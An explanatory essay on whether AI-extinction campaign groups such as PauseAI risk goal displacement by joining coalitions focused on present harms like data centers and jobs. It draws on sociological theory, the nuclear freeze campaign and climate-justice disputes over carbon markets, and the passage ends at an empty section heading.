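# Goal displacement when extinction-focused groups join present-harm coalitions against AI

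## What is goal displacement, and which groups are at risk of it?

Goal displacement happens when an organization's original aim gives way to another, often one that is easier to achieve or that keeps the organization going. Sociologists have studied it in political parties, government offices and charities for more than a century. It has lately become a worry for a handful of groups that campaign against advanced AI because they think it could kill or permanently disempower humanity. These extinction-focused groups want governments to stop companies from building ever more capable systems. A much larger public dislikes AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs, children's dependence on chatbots, deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people), or the power bills, noise and water use that come with the data centers where AI runs. An extinction-focused group that joins forces with this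 public may win it over, but may also spend the next few years working on these other issues instead of its own.

Present-harm coalitions attract extinction-focused groups largely because they draw more people. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand a pause in the development of advanced AI, according to PauseAI (2026), a volunteer network that helped organize the march and called it the largest AI protest yet. In Upper Merion, a Pennsylvania township near Philadelphia, more than 17,000 people signed a petition against a proposed data center campus, and the township's board rejected the plan, according to WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a petition in nearby Plymouth Township had more than 1,000 signatures when the developer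 withdrew its plan in November 2025.

The comparison slightly favors the petitions, since signing takes a few seconds and marching takes most of a Saturday. PauseAI can also collect names. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to its British branch within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a warning of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. On 21 November about 1,000 people marched to Downing Street under its banner, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, more than three times the February crowd. But the campaigns still differ in what their numbers can achieve. The Upper Merion board had the power to refuse the campus, and its members answer to local voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *North Coventry residents and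 leaders reject data center plan* (2026) reports that about 100 residents in a room were enough in North Coventry, another Pennsylvania township, where the supervisors voted 3–2 to reject a data center before the developer had even filed an application. No township can vote down frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A pause on it would need several governments to agree and then check on one another.

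*One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the branch's work, estimates that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months, and imagines an AI disaster bringing a million people to Westminster. At that pace, growing from 1,000 marchers to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years. That is slow for people who fear extinction within the decade, and allies who already have members, money and angry voters are the obvious shortcut.

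Campaigners disagree about whether to take this risk. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, a separate organization from the international network, described his group as a big tent, open to people who worry about AI for any reason as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. That condition matters because mixed motives do little harm when everyone makes the same demands, but problems start when newcomers bring their own. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who understand the problem poorly. He said the two sides already struggle to agree on data-center water use, for example.

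### Michels and Merton

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist and disappointed socialist, gave the classic account of goal displacement in 1911, in the book known in English as *Political Parties*. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, which had set out to replace capitalism with socialism but came to treat keeping the party intact as its aim. By the time he wrote, it had paid officials, newspapers and a large treasury, and its leaders avoided steps such as a general strike that might lead the state to break it up.

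The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, traced goal displacement to rules. An office adopts a rule to serve a purpose and trains its staff to obey it, and in time the staff obey it even when it defeats that purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence they required.

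A change of goal counts as displacement only if the original aim is still unmet. The charity now called the March of Dimes, for example, raised money to fight polio and turned to birth defects once vaccines had beaten the disease. That change doesn't count, and it is what one would hope a successful charity does.

Neither account quite fits a campaign group with a handful of staff. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and in the first half of 2026 it had funding only until the end of June. It has few rules and no large organization for officials to protect. It is tempted instead to ask for less, which would probably make it easier to win donors, meet ministers and attract marchers. The organizers described "large short-term incentives to water down our demands and message", and were glad to have a name that commits them to a pause. A coalition adds pressure, because partners with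 more people and money will want a say in what the joint campaign asks for.

### The two camps

PauseAI is the most visible of the extinction-focused groups. Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, started it online in 2023, and it now has chapters in 15 countries, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026). It wants a treaty that halts the training of the most advanced models, with an international agency to decide when it is safe to train more powerful ones. Its British organizers think such a treaty could be enforced because few companies make the specialized chips. ControlAI, a nonprofit that began in Britain, lobbies legislators one by one for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, California, drafts treaty texts, and PauseAI UK defers to it on enforcement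 details. Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban and has used civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids its members.

Present-harm groups oppose AI or its infrastructure over harms already felt or close at hand, and they vary much more. Harry Atkinson set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group's complaints in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* include misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and it asks for democratic oversight and regulation. Food & Water Watch, an American environmental nonprofit, organizes residents against data centers. It took credit for mobilizing the opposition in Hampden Township, Pennsylvania, where some 300 people signed a petition and all seven commissioners voted against a zoning change, according to Spotlight PA (2025). The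 Tech Workers Coalition recently helped employees of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter win contract terms against replacement by generative AI, and the Data Labelers Association in Kenya seeks better conditions for the workers who annotate training data. Extinction Rebellion also belongs here despite its name, because it is a climate group concerned with AI largely over the energy that data centers consume.

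The two camps overlap. Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, told Shaastra that she worries about people losing political influence once they lose their jobs to AI, a fear about both work and disempowerment. PauseAI UK's organizers regard job loss and autonomous weapons as serious in themselves and as a "stepping stone" to concern about extinction. Present-harm groups may also take up fears of extinction. On 5 December 2026, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people through London, and some of their placards read "Stop AI before it stops us" (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

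### A ladder of demands

The demands that circulate in these coalitions run from narrow to broad, and only those near the top act on frontier development itself.

| Demand | What it would do | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rules for minors | Limit how companion chatbots may treat users under 18 | None directly; the rules cover finished products |
| Disclosure | Oblige companies to publish safety plans or report incidents | None directly; training goes on in fuller view |
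| Local siting limits | Let a town or county refuse a data center | None directly; the developer can build elsewhere |
| National data-center moratorium | Halt permits or construction across a country for a time | Indirect; computing power grows more slowly |
| Pre-release approval | Forbid the release of a model until a regulator consents | Direct, but only at the point of release |
| Pause on frontier AI | Stop the training of more capable models until some condition is met | Direct |
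| Superintelligence ban | Prohibit the building of AI beyond a set level of ability | Direct |

The victories in Pennsylvania show how far local goals can be from the goal of slowing AI development. The North Coventry proposal was for what its developer called a "boutique" data center of 120,000 square feet, a type that predates the giant AI campuses, and he said he would look for another site. In Plymouth Township, the developer hinted at a tenant in the life sciences. In East Whiteland, months of opposition led a developer to drop a plan for 1.7 million square feet and return to its 2024 plan, according to Food & Water Watch's *East Whiteland, PA Data Center Developer Withdraws Application After Fierce Public Opposition* (2026). Residents got much of what they wanted each time, but it would be hard to argue that these victories delayed any AI laboratory's training of a model by even a day.

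A national moratorium is different because computing power is one of the main inputs to frontier AI, but it would leave existing data centers running, and companies could build abroad. Pre-release approval is harder to classify. It applies to the most capable models, but a company could train one and use it internally, for instance to help design its successor, without ever asking to release it. Requiring a license before training would close that gap. A frontier demand is therefore one aimed at the development of the most capable AI itself, whether through a pause, a cap, a license before training, or a ban on superintelligence. A ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, is also a frontier demand. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* (2026) reported that 100 or more protesters called for this ban outside Anthropic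 during its stock market debut in November 2026.

The order is only rough. A superintelligence ban lasts longer than a pause but might allow a lot of development below the banned level, and a data-center moratorium could cost the industry more than an approval scheme with a lenient regulator. The ladder can still be used to see which direction a coalition has moved.

### Adoption, absorption and four tests

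Adoption happens when a present-harm coalition takes up a frontier demand and spends effort on it. A union that signs a letter for a pause and never mentions it again has not adopted the demand. Absorption happens when an extinction-focused group ends up working for the coalition's narrower goals and its frontier demand lapses. A pause group that also lobbies for child-safety rules has not been absorbed as long as it keeps pressing for the pause. Many alliances will end in neither outcome, with partners who hold a joint march and then return to their separate campaigns.

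What evidence would tell these outcomes apart? Four things are open to observation, at least in part.

The wording of whatever the partners sign together needs a close reading, as the February march shows. PauseAI's press release presented a pause as the demand of everyone who marched, but its list of partners attached the call for a global pause to PauseAI UK alone, while Pull the Plug's entry concerned "societal harms from current AI products". *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, then attributed the call for a pause to the whole coalition. Speakers can also blur the difference. PauseAI's chief executive told the crowd that groups with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down, a phrase that fits almost every demand on the ladder. Pull the Plug's invitation to its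 own march in December asked for oversight and regulation and did not mention a pause.

The second test is where a group's money and staff time go, since its statements may not match its work. Groups seldom publish timesheets, but their budgets, job advertisements and lists of current campaigns give a fair idea. PauseAI UK's plans for 2026 included a campaign for a law on developers' liability and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which would send reports of novel AI-enabled attacks to the government's AI Security Institute. The organizers called the liability law the most useful legislation Britain could realistically pass in the short term, which is very close to "easier to win" in the definition of goal displacement. They also planned a protest at least twice the size of February's, and held one that demanded a treaty. Goal displacement would show up as a change over several years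 in the share of resources going to each kind of work, compared with the share before the group had allies.

Passing a bill forces a coalition to make choices that a march does not, so the third test is what the coalition gives up in the process. Suppose legislators offer strong protections for children who use chatbots in return for a clause under which federal law overrides state rules on frontier developers (preemption). A present-harm group might reasonably accept. An extinction-focused partner that endorses the deal has compromised on its own demand, even if its website still states that demand. Successive drafts of the bill and the list of organizations that back the final text are usually public, so the results of this test are the hardest of the four to misrepresent.

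The last test is whether the group still states its frontier demand in public, both to its supporters and to audiences that don't want to hear it. Silence is strong evidence of absorption, but repeating the demand is weaker evidence against it. A group can repeat a demand for years after it has stopped working toward it, much as Michels's Social Democrats kept talking about revolution.

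## How do coalitions settle on shared demands?

Michels attributed the loss of an organization's goal to its own officials. In 1966 the sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that he had described one outcome among several. Groups in a movement compete for members and money, and public interest in their cause rises and falls, so a group may also vanish, merge, split or turn more radical. Zald and Ash expected this loss of goals mainly in groups they called becalmed, which have enough supporters to keep going but no prospect of winning soon. The Townsend movement, which campaigned in the 1930s for a federal pension of $200 a month for Americans over 60, became one of these groups. Congress created Social Security instead, and the remaining clubs lasted for years as places to meet friends, while the leaders sold members vitamin pills.

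Zald and Ash also predicted that coalitions are most likely when victory is close or when the partners share one goal that can't be divided. Groups that oppose AI meet neither condition. A pause on frontier AI does not look close, and the demand to "slow AI down" is easy to divide, because legislators can grant the part about chatbots and children and leave out the rest.

### Why groups join forces

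Suzanne Staggenborg (1986) found that American pro-choice organizations cooperated when abortion rights were threatened, for instance by a cut in Medicaid funding, and when an opportunity arose, such as a state loosening its law. In their review *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) attribute this largely to money. Supporters give more when there is something to win or lose, so the groups compete less and can spare staff for joint work. Once the emergency passes, donations fall and each group has to focus on its own needs again.

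By this reasoning, AI groups are most likely to commit to joint campaigns in months like September 2026, when sign-ups to PauseAI's British branch surged. They will have to keep their promises in quieter months, and in a group with a handful of staff, one organizer promised to a campaign can be a large share of the team.

Shared beliefs matter too, though scholars disagree about how much. Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke (2010) compared published case studies and found that most coalitions rested on compatible ideologies, often combined with plentiful resources. A shared threat did not bring together groups whose beliefs were far apart. But Jeffrey Haydu (2012) described a coalition whose members shared very few beliefs. In the late nineteenth century, the Farmers' Alliance, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the National Consumers' League all campaigned against adulterated food.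 The farmers blamed big business in the East, the temperance women thought impure food gave people a taste for drink, and the consumers' league appealed to women's duty to protect the household.

Van Dyke and Amos reconcile these findings by looking at how closely the partners work together. Groups that meet for a single event can hold quite different beliefs, while groups that meet regularly over many months need to agree on more. A two-year campaign for a bill therefore requires more agreement than a march against AI, which can include almost anyone. Haydu's case applies only partly here because his partners had different reasons for opposing the same thing, which is roughly the condition PauseAI US sets for its big tent, whereas most present-harm groups also have their own demands.

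Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, applied Van Dyke and Amos's conditions to the donors, researchers and nonprofits that work on extreme risks from AI. They found most of the conditions in place: a shared culture, growing political interest, plenty of money, and "bridge builders" such as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose conferences bring very different people together. But the resulting alliances were mostly with AI companies. Attempts to work with AI ethics advocates, whom Campos and Schiff considered more natural allies, largely failed. The chapter is mainly about funders and research institutes and treats street campaigns as a very small part of the sector, so it is more useful for understanding how the extinction-focused camp is funded than how it protests.

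### One issue or several

Partners then have to decide how much to put in the joint demand. Steven Barkan described this choice in a 1979 article on the American movement against nuclear power. A group could oppose reactors alone, which kept it open to conservative people living near a planned plant, or it could link reactors to nuclear weapons and economic injustice, which might attract other activists but put off some of the neighbors. Barkan explained such dilemmas mainly by the movement's need for outside support. Gary Downey, who did fieldwork in 1978 and 1979 inside the Clamshell Alliance, a New England group that opposed a reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, disagreed in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, giving more weight to members' beliefs. If Barkan is right, a group can choose whichever demand would bring in the most people. Downey's account suggests that some members joined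 because of what the group stood for and may leave if that changes.

The peace movement made the same choice soon afterward. Maar recounts in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that one network wanted a three-year moratorium on both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, while the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body, wanted the United States to freeze its arsenal on its own. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that she circulated a draft among leading peace activists, collected their comments, and published it in April 1980 with the Quaker committee and two other peace organizations. The proposal dropped both nuclear power and the idea that one side should go first. It was short enough to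 print on a ballot, and a national conference of peace groups adopted it as their common strategy in March 1981.

A group can also keep its demand and widen the reasons it gives for it. David Snow and colleagues (1986) used the term "frame extension" for widening a movement's message to cover the concerns of people it wants to recruit. One of their cases was a peace coalition in Austin, Texas, whose organizers saw few Black or Hispanic residents at their rallies and added racial discrimination to their message. In a 2000 review of later research, Snow and Robert Benford noted that groups that extended their message often fell into disputes over ideological purity, efficiency and turf.

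American suffragists won a powerful ally after they changed their argument for the vote. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, was the largest women's organization in the United States by the late nineteenth century, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell (2002) found that suffrage groups and the Union did not work together at first because they disagreed about the roles of men and women. Joint campaigns followed after the suffragists began to stress how women differed from men and what special knowledge women would bring to politics. The larger organization adopted the suffragists' demand for the vote, and the suffragists changed only their argument.

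Alliances also caused problems for the women's suffrage movement. An online history by the Oregon Secretary of State describes how opponents of votes for women stoked fears that women voters would end the sale of alcohol. Allies expected support in return. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that suffrage organizations sometimes wrecked partnerships by accepting support without returning it, and that alliances with labor unions were especially hard to keep.

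The Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta in Nigeria, played down their main demand, self-government, to win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, according to Clifford Bob (2005), whose work Van Dyke and Amos summarize. They campaigned on pollution and economic exploitation instead. Their partners had the money and the international audience, and Van Dyke and Amos single out a large gap in resources as a reason for caution about joining a coalition.

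The two cases suggest a rough way to tell frame extension from the start of absorption. A pause group that tells parents "the companies that can't control a chatbot are trying to build something far more powerful" is extending its frame, as the suffragists did. If it leaves the pause out of its leaflet for parents, it is doing what the Ogoni did, though that leaflet may well recruit more parents.

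Coalition partners sometimes come to support each other's demands over time. Brian Obach (1999) studied a network of unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin that lasted ten years. Its members gradually took up issues on which they had never taken a stand. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes parents' groups will come to support an AI pause. But the unions had provided much of the network's staff, and the network collapsed when that support declined. Many extinction-focused campaigners also think they have less than ten years.

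### An invented example

Suppose three groups plan a joint campaign: a pause group with 100 members, a parents' group with 1,000, and a network of 5,000 residents who oppose data centers. They can demand a pause on frontier AI, a data-center moratorium, or both, and members turn out only for a campaign they can accept.

| Joint demand | Pause group (100) | Parents' group (1,000) | Residents' network (5,000) | Total |
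|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause alone | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Moratorium alone | 50 | 900 | 4,500 | 5,450 |
| Both | 100 | 800 | 3,500 | 4,400 |

The moratorium alone draws 1,050 more people than demanding both the moratorium and the pause, because adding the pause drives away 1,100 parents and residents and brings in only 50 people from the pause group. Persuasion could reverse this only if it won back more than 1,050 of those 1,100.

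Suppose the pause group also has a generous donor and staff who know how to draft a bill, and it will withdraw both unless the coalition makes the double demand. Let *v* be the number of members the partners would give up to keep this help. The double demand wins if 4,400 + *v* exceeds 5,450, so *v* must be more than 1,050, over ten times the group's own membership. This is possible, since a residents' network that can already fill a hall might well prefer a good lawyer to another thousand people.

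The value of the help depends on what the partners can get elsewhere, though. If a foundation gives the residents' network a grant for lawyers, *v* shrinks and the pause drops off the joint platform, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. The pause group's leverage also depends on its donors. Campos and Schiff criticize the extreme-risk camp for relying on a few wealthy givers, and a donor who is content with a moratorium can easily end that leverage.

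The threat to leave must also be believable. The pause group's partners know that it has only 100 marchers on its own. If it has come to depend on the coalition's mailing list or a share of joint grants, leaving would hurt it more than it would hurt them. It therefore probably has the most bargaining power at the beginning, before it has built its budget around the joint campaign. If it never threatens to leave, its donor's money and its staff's time go into a moratorium campaign, and judged by where its resources go, it is on the way to absorption.

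The arithmetic equates crowd size with the chance of winning, and it overlooks that a group that fears extinction may prefer a small chance of a pause to a good chance of a moratorium. It assumes members' opinions stay fixed, though in Wisconsin they changed over ten years. It ignores trust, which Van Dyke and Amos list among the factors that sustain coalitions and which an ultimatum would damage. It also leaves out a compromise in which the partners could all sign up for the moratorium while the pause group stays free to campaign separately for its own demand. Most important, the example ends when the groups agree, before any legislator has seen the demand.

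### Co-optation and the nuclear freeze

Philip Selznick brought the idea of co-optation into sociology with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal agency that built dams in the American South. The agency needed local support, so it ran its farm program through the state agricultural colleges. The colleges were close to the better-off farmers, and the agency came to side with those farmers against other New Deal programs meant for the poor. Selznick called this informal co-optation, because the people brought in gained real influence. In formal co-optation, they get seats and titles but no real power. The agency was stronger than the colleges, yet its goals changed, so a group that is co-opted doesn't always lose. A campaigner whom a minister appoints to an advisory panel on AI, with no vote and no budget, should expect formal co-optation.

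David Meyer, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993) that American government routinely splits and weakens movements by offering challengers many places to take part, often only as a ritual. His case was the campaign for Randall Forsberg's proposed nuclear freeze.

By April 1982, 74 per cent of Americans in one poll supported the freeze, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield had introduced a freeze resolution in March. Even their resolution was softer than Forsberg's proposal, since it asked the superpowers to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze and would not have had the force of law. In August the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 and passed a rival one that called for reductions to equal levels before a freeze. President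 Reagan supported that order, which would have let his weapons program continue in the meantime.

In a memo that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library, James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, argued that the administration would fail to co-opt any significant part of the nuclear freeze movement unless it adopted "freeze language". Another official advised against mocking people who were strongly attached to the idea of a freeze, since their beliefs might have moral roots.

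In November 1982, nuclear freeze measures won on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but opponents had added many amendments, including one that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Both sides claimed victory. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a freeze amendment.

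At its December 1983 conference, the freeze campaign responded by strengthening its demand. It decided to press Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. Some members of Congress had voted for both the freeze and the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Under the new demand they had to choose, and the freeze lost supporters in Congress. Some of the earlier majority had evidently backed the resolution only because it didn't require them to vote against any weapons.

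The campaign itself does not fit the definition of absorption. Congress diluted the text, and within seven months the campaigners had proposed a stricter one, but they lost their allies. An extinction-focused group could face the same situation if a legislature passed a "pause" full of exceptions, and would have to decide whether to celebrate or denounce the vote.

Historians and sociologists disagree about how bad the outcome of the nuclear freeze campaign was. Maar blames politicians who won elections on the freeze and then compromised on it, as well as Reagan's 1983 missile defense plan, which co-opted the campaign's momentum. A retrospective from the Foreign Policy Association likewise says that Reagan weakened the movement by embracing disarmament, and that people then stopped paying attention to the freeze. Meyer judges the outcome less harshly in *How to Save the World*. He argues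 that movements usually fade once governments appear to be managing the problem, and that the freeze campaign pushed Reagan back toward arms control, which gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room for the reforms that helped end the Cold War. He advises organizers to claim victories far smaller than the ones they demanded.

How well this advice suits campaigners against superintelligence depends on what they believe about partial measures. A weak law is worth having if a slower race gives researchers time to make AI safe. If a superintelligence built in 2035 would be as deadly as one built in 2030, a weak law is worth much less, and it may persuade the public that someone has dealt with the problem. Meyer gives an example of that danger. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the number of tests rose afterward because governments held them underground.

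### Radical flanks

A group that leaves a coalition or never joins one may still affect it. An extreme campaign may make a milder one seem sensible to the public, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect, or the public may judge the milder one as harshly as the extreme one. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has applied the idea to campaigns against AI.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about one activist group, whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied separately, and then about a moderate group, which was described identically to everyone. In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical agenda was to end all human consumption of animals, and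 the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood. In the second, on climate change, the radical agenda was to end fossil fuel use within a year, while the moderate version of that agenda allowed fifteen years to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings. The radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

Radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group in both experiments by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small effect. A radical agenda made no detectable difference to that support in either, but it reduced support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its agenda was radical, a bigger drop than the one from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics were radical.

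This is discouraging for PauseAI, which combines a radical demand with lawful marches. If the result carries over, the demand would lose PauseAI public support without making an allied data-center campaign look more moderate. Stop AI, which has used civil disobedience, might help its allies slightly more, though sitting in a doorway is much less extreme than throwing stones.

The result may not carry over so neatly. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge makes a favorable contrast more likely. Outside an experiment, industry lobbyists would tell people that the two groups were really one. The evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people invented newspaper articles about a British campaign over university catering (485 participants) and an American campaign against fracking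 (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but its only effect in the second was to lower support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which such tactics reduced support for the cause itself, while Simpson and colleagues found no such reduction.

These experiments measured public opinion after people had read a page or two. Coalitions also need money, and the best-known evidence on funding comes from the civil rights movement. Herbert Haines (1984) found that outside donations to moderate Black organizations grew during the 1960s as more radical groups became prominent. Donation records alone can't show that the radical groups caused this growth, because, as Simpson and colleagues point out, a group may turn radical when it sees a moderate rival pulling ahead.

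## Why did environmental justice groups break with climate organizations over carbon markets?

People who fear a global harm and people who live beside a local one have tried to work together before, on climate change. National organizations such as the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) wanted to cut U.S. greenhouse gas emissions. Environmental justice groups, which represent mostly poor, Black and Latino neighborhoods near refineries, power plants and factories, wanted cleaner air in those neighborhoods. Burning less fossil fuel serves both aims, but the two sides split over carbon markets, which let a company pay others to cut emissions instead of cutting its own.

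### How a carbon market works

Under cap-and-trade, a government issues a limited number of allowances, each letting a company emit one metric ton of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, and reduces that number over time. A company that emits more than its allowances permit can buy spare ones from a company that has found cheaper ways to cut emissions. Most programs also accept offsets, which are credits for reductions made outside the capped industries, for example by a forestry project in another state.

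Suppose a refinery in a city and a cement plant in the desert each emit 100,000 tons a year, and the state gives each 80,000 allowances. Cutting a ton costs the refinery $100 and the cement plant $30. The cement plant cuts 40,000 tons and sells its 20,000 spare allowances to the refinery for $50 each. The refinery pays $1 million instead of the $2 million it would have spent cutting 20,000 tons itself, and the cement plant makes a profit on the sale. Total emissions fall by a fifth, but the refinery still emits as much as before.

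Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but burning fuel also releases fine particles, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants that make people nearby ill. *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto et al., 2018) found that when a Californian facility's greenhouse gas emissions changed by 1 per cent, its fine particle emissions changed by about 0.66 per cent in the same direction. By that measure, ordering every plant to cut carbon by a fifth would reduce a refinery's fine particle emissions by about 13 per cent, whereas under carbon trading the refinery can buy permits and cut nothing. People of color made up 71 per cent of the typical neighborhood within 2.5 miles of a regulated facility in California, compared with 53 per cent of the typical neighborhood farther away.

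### The suit against California's plan

California's climate law of 2006, AB 32, required the state to bring its emissions back to 1990 levels by 2020. It left the method to the California Air Resources Board, which put a carbon market at the center of its plan. Environmental justice advocates sued in June 2009. They objected to the use of cap-and-trade, according to *Association of Irritated Residents*, a page on the law scholars' blog Legal Planet.

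The trial court rejected the advocates' claim that the plan violated AB 32 but agreed that the board had not properly considered alternatives to a market, according to the Climate Litigation Database. In May 2011 it ordered the board to stop work on the program. An appeals court let the work resume in June and upheld the plan a year later. The advocates won a short delay and an order to study the alternatives, but no limit on any particular refinery.

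When the market began in 2013, the board gave away more than 90 per cent of the allowances for the first two years. Companies could also use offsets for up to 8 per cent of what they owed. Cushing and colleagues point out that the cap was due to fall by only 3 to 3.5 per cent a year from 2015, so companies could in principle meet the whole reduction with offsets, without cutting their own emissions. The legislature set aside a quarter of the program's revenue for climate projects in or for disadvantaged communities, including the justice groups' neighborhoods. But the groups had asked for cleaner plants, which the market did not require.

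### The federal bargain of 2009

Meanwhile, national climate organizations were pursuing a carbon market for the whole country. In 2007 some of them formed the U.S. Climate Action Partnership with large corporations, and each member paid $100,000 a year in dues. The partnership published a detailed blueprint in January 2009, and in June the House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, 219 to 212. The Senate never voted on its own version. Its Democratic leader gave up in July 2010, with no prospect of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

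In *Naming the Problem*, a report on the failure, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) argued that the partnership's two sides were unequal. The companies could help write the bill while belonging to trade associations that lobbied against it, but the environmental groups had staked everything on a deal. In such a bargain "the needy, inflexible side will surely give more", and the groups repeatedly gave ground on free allowances and offsets, which allow a refinery to go on polluting its neighborhood.

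The climate organizations had far more money than the justice groups in California, but they were the weaker partner when they negotiated with corporations. Extinction-focused groups that ally with AI companies could be the weaker partner too.

Skocpol compared the cap-and-trade campaign with the one for health insurance reform, which became law in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organizations, spent about $47 million. It required each organization on its steering committee to contribute two staff members and at least $500,000 in resources, and it built networks in dozens of states that could press members of Congress at home. The coalition kept pushing for the rest of the health bill after its favorite demand, a public insurance plan, was dropped. Climate donors spent far more, but mostly on lobbying in Washington and on advertising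 that seldom explained what the climate bill would do for people. In May 2009, only 24 per cent of Americans in one poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

Advertising for the climate bill moved away from climate change. One large campaign promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security", but the bill didn't get enough votes. Consultants then advised environmentalists to talk about green jobs, public health or foreign oil and avoid mentioning global warming. This messaging resembles the leaflet that leaves out the pause.

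As a remedy, Skocpol proposed "cap and dividend", in which companies buy all their permits and the government returns most of the money to citizens in equal payments. A 2009 bill along these lines would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year. She thought unions, churches and pensioners' associations might organize for the policy, but conceded that it had no movement behind it at the time.

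One of several replies to Skocpol in the environmental magazine Grist argued that if the recession had come at another time, or the Senate had had no filibuster, the bill would have passed and everyone would be praising the partnership's strategy. One failed bill can't show whether the strategy or the timing was at fault. The comparison with health reform supports Skocpol's argument, because that bill passed despite the same recession and Republican opposition. But health reform also had decades of Democratic commitment behind it and offered people something they could use.

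Another reply in Grist questioned whether passing the bill would have been much of a victory. A partial health care law still insures millions of people, but a small price on carbon may do little about a problem that gets worse with every year of delay. Skocpol's advice to build a broad coalition doesn't resolve this, since a coalition broad enough to win may agree only on a law too weak to matter.

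### Washington State's carbon tax

In 2016, Washington State voted on Initiative 732, a carbon tax devised by a small group of economists. It would have charged $25 per metric ton and returned the money through tax cuts. About three-quarters of the revenue would have gone to lowering the sales tax and supplementing the federal tax credit for low-income workers, according to republicEn, a conservative climate group.

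Many likely supporters of a carbon tax declined to back it, including the state's labor council and Front and Centered, a coalition of groups in communities of color. They preferred a plan that would have spent 75 per cent of the revenue on clean energy and 25 per cent on disadvantaged communities. The executive director of OneAmerica, a social justice organization, told Fortune (2016) that the initiative lacked input from communities of color. Opponents writing in Common Dreams (2016) cited an official estimate that the initiative would cost the state a net $797.2 million over six fiscal years, a figure its supporters disputed.

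Environmental organizations also disagreed with one another about the initiative. The Sierra Club and the Washington Environmental Council opposed it, while Audubon Washington, a bird conservation group, supported it. "We don't have time to wait," Audubon Washington's director told Fortune. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years have even more reason to make the same argument to their allies.

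Voters rejected the initiative by a wide margin. Front and Centered's *Voters Reject I-732, 'Revenue-Neutral' Approach to a Carbon Tax* attributes the result to opposition from communities of color, though the group campaigned against the measure and has an interest in taking credit for its defeat. Supporters of a carbon price then worked with the justice groups on a new initiative, I-1631, which put all the revenue into investments instead of tax cuts. According to Vox (2018), the reasoning was that unions and low-income communities have urgent problems of their own and will not organize for a climate measure unless it brings them visible benefits. Sharing the money united the coalition, but voters rejected this initiative too, in 2018.

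### The bargains of 2017 and 2025

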